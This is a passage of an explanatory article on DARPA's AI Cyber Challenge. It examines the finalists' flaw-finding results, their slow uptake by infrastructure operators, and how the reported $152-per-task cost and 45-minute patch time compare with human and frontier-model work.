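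Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the boot loader U-Boot. The projects had fixed nine of the flaws and confirmed another eight. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in ordinary applications, according to Woeste. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that some of the kernel flaws could have let attackers cripple devices used in critical infrastructure.

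Theori has turned its system into a commercial product called Xint, which has found flaws in Redis, in the databases Postgres and MariaDB, and in the kernel that macOS and the iPhone share. Trail of Bits has not commercialized Buttercup and works mostly on open-source packages.

### Slow uptake by infrastructure operators

DARPA has had less success with the operators of power, water and health systems, which the contest was officially created to help secure. It has briefed the industry councils for several sectors and introduced the teams to individual operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some operators didn't understand how the AI systems would work in their environment, others thought their own security staff were enough, and some wanted the help but couldn't get permission.

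Another obstacle is that the contest systems need source code, while device makers often ship firmware only as binary code, the numeric instructions a processor runs. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for binary code, which it uses with the Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices. Cybersecurity Dive calls that partnership the biggest success so far. Operators who don't want to work with the teams may still benefit, because their suppliers build open-source packages into devices, and fixes to those packages should reach the operators eventually.

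### Comparison with Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected open-source projects access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The finalists were not very impressed. Nighswander of Theori, which sells a competing product, called it "very cool" but said such capabilities were not new to his team. Both the contest systems and Mythos have searched curl. AISLE, another competitor, reports that Mythos scanned curl's 176,000 lines of C and that Stenberg, after reviewing the results, credited it with one noteworthy issue. The contest systems had found three flaws in curl, of unknown severity, and FuzzingBrain later found a way around one of curl's authentication checks, which the project fixed. Both counts are small, perhaps because so many AI tools had already searched the code.

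## Cost and speed compared with human work

According to DARPA, teams in the final spent about $152 per successful task, and their systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal.

A task here is any one accepted submission, whether a proof, a patch, a SARIF judgement or a bundle. A system that proves a flaw, patches it and bundles the two has completed three tasks. Carney's slides use this definition, as did Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). Some press coverage used the wrong unit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gave $152 as the average cost to find and patch a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put "$152 Per Fix" in a heading, although its text correctly gives the cost per task.

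### What the $152 covers

According to Carney's slides, the teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 on language models and the rest on cloud computing. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, a number that DARPA's announcement doesn't state and that is far too high to be a count of distinct results. The submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues imply about 430 successes, even when a flaw counts once for every team that found it. These comprise about 203 correct proofs, 99 correct patches, 38 correct SARIF judgements and 91 correct bundles.

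Duplicate proofs probably explain the difference. The teams submitted 2,519 proofs, including the 1,200 or more that Lacrosse submitted for a single flaw. If DARPA counted those, Lacrosse, the lowest-scoring system, supplied about half of the successes. Without duplicates, the average would be about $830 per success.

The cost per flaw matters more to someone who wants software fixed. The same $359,000 is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws the systems found, or $8,300 for each of the 43 they patched. Including the 25 previously unknown flaws, 12 of which were patched, lowers the cost to about $4,500 per flaw found and $6,500 per flaw patched. These figures are unofficial, and they overstate what a single user would pay because seven teams were searching the same code and often finding the same flaws.

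### Spending by team

Looking at each team's spending separately avoids that duplication. Trail of Bits and Zhang et al. give the same spending totals for the three winners. The costs below are those totals divided by each team's number of correct proofs (cost per flaw) or correct patches (cost per patch).

| Team | Total spending | Language models | Flaws found | Cost per flaw found | Correct patches | Cost per correct patch |
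|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 43 | $2,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 28 | $1,400 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 34 | $940 | 20 | $1,600 |

The counts include real and planted flaws because both earned points. Both cost columns divide the team's total cost, so adding them together would count the same spending twice.

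Theori spent the least per correct patch of all seven teams, which is consistent with the "Thrifty" award DARPA gave it for spending the least per flaw patched. It also spent the least per point, at $151, followed by Trail of Bits at $181 and Team Atlanta at $263. But Theori's RoboDuck and Trail of Bits' Buttercup stopped working partway through the round, so their spending covers less work than Team Atlanta's, and what they would have spent on later flaws cannot be known.

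Trail of Bits was the only team to spend more on language models than on computing. Almost all of its language model spending, $20,600, went to Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 processed at least 6.1 billion tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) for the team's system, Buttercup. The model read about 31 tokens for every token it wrote, so most of the bill was for reading code and tool output.

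42-b3yond-6ug, by contrast, relied mainly on fuzzing. It spent $39,800 in total, only $1,100 of it on language models, and found 41 flaws at about $970 each. That was nearly as cheap as Theori, though many of the planted flaws suited fuzzing. But its three correct patches cost about $13,000 each because of the bug in its submission code.

All of these costs could probably have been lower. The teams had little reason to economise, because their cloud and language-model budgets came from outside funders and spending did not affect their scores. Even so, five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their language-model credits. Team Atlanta used the largest share of both budgets, with 87% of its cloud allowance and 59% of its credits.

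### What the bills leave out

The $359,000 covers only machines and models during the scored round. The seven finalists also received $2 million each for development, a total of $14 million, or about 39 times the cost of the round. Team Atlanta alone had 42 members. Development is a one-off cost and anyone can now download the systems free, so not all of this spending should be attributed to the 43 patches. But an organisation that had to build such a system itself would also have to pay for its development.

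People had also done much of the preparation. The 24 projects came with 301 ready-made harnesses, and five teams had gathered starting inputs beforehand, mostly from public fuzzing databases and GitHub.

The largest omission may be the cost of checking the results. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test of two simple patching agents, the models cost $341 in total, or about $3 for each of the 110 patches that passed the automatic checks. Manually checking whether those patches were correct took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 44 minutes of expert time per patch, which almost certainly cost far more than the models did.

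The previously unknown flaws needed human work as well, since Ada Logics had to reproduce each one before OSTIF reported it.

### When the 45-minute clock started

DARPA's announcement says that teams "submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes", and Carney's slides give the same figure as the average time to patch. Neither source says when the timing started, though a reader would naturally assume that it started when the system received the code.

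DARPA's figure for the average patch time can't be right if it is an ordinary average over all patches. Zhang and colleagues found that the average patch arrived 23.8% of the way through the time allowed for its challenge, which is 1.4 hours into a six-hour delta scan or 2.9 hours into a 12-hour full scan. Even if every patch had been for a delta scan, the average would have been nearly twice DARPA's figure.

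The gap remains even without the rejected patches. On Carney's scoreboard, the teams earned 534 points for patches before the accuracy multiplier, an average of about 5.4 out of a possible 6 for each of 99 correct patches. Under the time formula, a patch earns 5.4 points if the system submits it a fifth of the way through a scan, which is 1.2 hours into a delta scan or 2.4 hours into a full scan.

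DARPA may have measured from the point when a system had a proof of the flaw, which would leave out the time spent finding it. Atlantis stopped work on any patch that took more than 30 minutes, so an average of 45 minutes for the repair alone is plausible. If this guess is correct, Fisher's description of the systems' speed as "game changing" applies only to repair.

The comparison with the semifinal's two hours has the same problem, and the time limits also differed. Both averages also leave out failures, such as the 20 planted flaws in the final that no system patched correctly.

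Trail of Bits and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain each scored less than five minutes into a task. Four teams wrote one-line patches, while Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, scored with a patch of more than 300 lines, which would take a maintainer much longer to review.

### Comparisons with human work

No human team attempted the same challenges, so every comparison with people relies on figures from elsewhere.

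DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which it said range "from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars". ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* repeats the comparison. But a bounty normally pays for the discovery of a new flaw in software that people use, and the amount depends on how serious the flaw is. The $152 is the cost of one accepted submission, which might be one of many proofs of a flaw that the organisers had planted. The winners' costs of $940 to $2,400 per flaw found are a fairer comparison, and they fall within the bounty range. They also include an attempt at a patch, which a bounty report often lacks.

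DARPA later paid finalists something much like a bounty. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said on the podcast that their extra prize money would come in steps of $10,000, which fits the average of $10,000 per flaw that DARPA eventually paid. That average is about 66 times the advertised cost of a task, but it also had to cover people's work with the software's maintainers, which the contest did not require.

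The 491-day average for patching a flaw in health care covers the time hospitals take to install a patch that is already available, whereas a cyber reasoning system's work ends once the patch is written. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H explained this in the spring, citing industry data, in CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). At DEF CON, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, gave the 491 days as the time it takes to patch a flaw in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models*. Infosecurity Magazine reported the 491 days directly after the 45 minutes, although the two figures cover different stages of patching.

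O'Neill said the delay occurs because hospitals run around the clock, can't simply restart their machines and depend on specialised old devices. Writing patches faster doesn't solve these problems and could lengthen the queue of patches waiting to be installed. The systems can also test patches, which might help. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that much of his discussion with infrastructure operators is about testing, since many of them struggle to test a patch on customised equipment.

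Tyler Nighswander of Theori made the boldest comparison, telling Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that AI can do in hours, often with better results, a security assessment that used to take several people six months. He has seen both kinds of work up close, but Theori sells such assessments, and he gave no example of people and a system examining the same software. The final can't support the claim either, because it rewarded only flaws that a harness could reach, while a human assessor may also look for design mistakes and insecure settings.

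Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* offers a more useful benchmark, estimating that engineers spend 6 to 40 hours on each flaw, at a cost of hundreds or thousands of dollars. The winners spent a similar amount, $1,600 to $3,300 per correct patch, though that cost also covers finding the flaws. The article's other benchmarks, such as a median of 35 days to fix a critical flaw in a web application, measure calendar time, and an engineer may spend most of those 35 days on other work.

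### The case for the systems

Officials were making the cost argument before the final. In a DARPA announcement after the semifinal, Carney said AI systems could patch flaws in minutes and far more cheaply, though the semifinal average was two hours. On the podcast, Winchell called insecure old code a problem "beyond human scale", and Carney said the greatest need was for patches, since many people already work on automated ways to find flaws. Volunteers maintain much of this code, and few of their projects could ask an expert to examine every change. The realistic alternative to an automated system is often no examination at all, so the case for the systems doesn't depend on the speed and cost figures.

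The least favourable calculation puts the cost at $8,300 per patched flaw, which includes work duplicated across seven teams. Many companies could afford that, and Theori's system spent only $1,600 per patched flaw. The systems worked through the challenges in six days without human help. An organisation that needs more capacity can rent more machines the same day, whereas experienced security researchers are scarce. Fisher also called the results "the worst it's ever going to be" and expected the technology to keep improving.

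The argument is weaker for small projects. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said the price was reasonable for "virtually any organization". But Atlantis, which ran to the end, cost about $2,000 per challenge, and most challenges covered a single code change. A volunteer project that accepts several changes a day could not pay that for each one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual developers and small teams need systems that run on one machine at minimal cost. Trail of Bits has released a version of Buttercup for laptops, though the full system's contest results don't show how well that version performs.

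DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code analysed also makes the scale sound larger than it was. Seven challenges used almost identical copies of Wireshark, which together account for about 34 million of those lines.

### Price compared with frontier models

By 2026 the finalists were comparing their prices with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Trent Brunson, who directs research and development at Trail of Bits, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies searching their code with Claude might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get "very low-information bugs". Cybersecurity Dive describes the finalists' open-source tools as far cheaper and similarly effective.

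The finalists have a commercial interest in this comparison, since Theori sells its system and Trail of Bits sells security services. The bills from the final were $39,600 for Trail of Bits and $103,300 for Team Atlanta, which are not obviously smaller than Brunson's $50,000. But those bills covered dozens of challenges, and Brunson didn't say how much code his $50,000 would search.

The open-source systems are free to download but cost money to run, and they query models from the same companies that make frontier models. They can save money only by using those models less, for example by leaving routine searching to a fuzzer. Such a saving is plausible, given how cheaply 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws. To test this, someone would have to run a finalist's system and a frontier model on the same code, then publish the cost of each and the number of real flaws each found.
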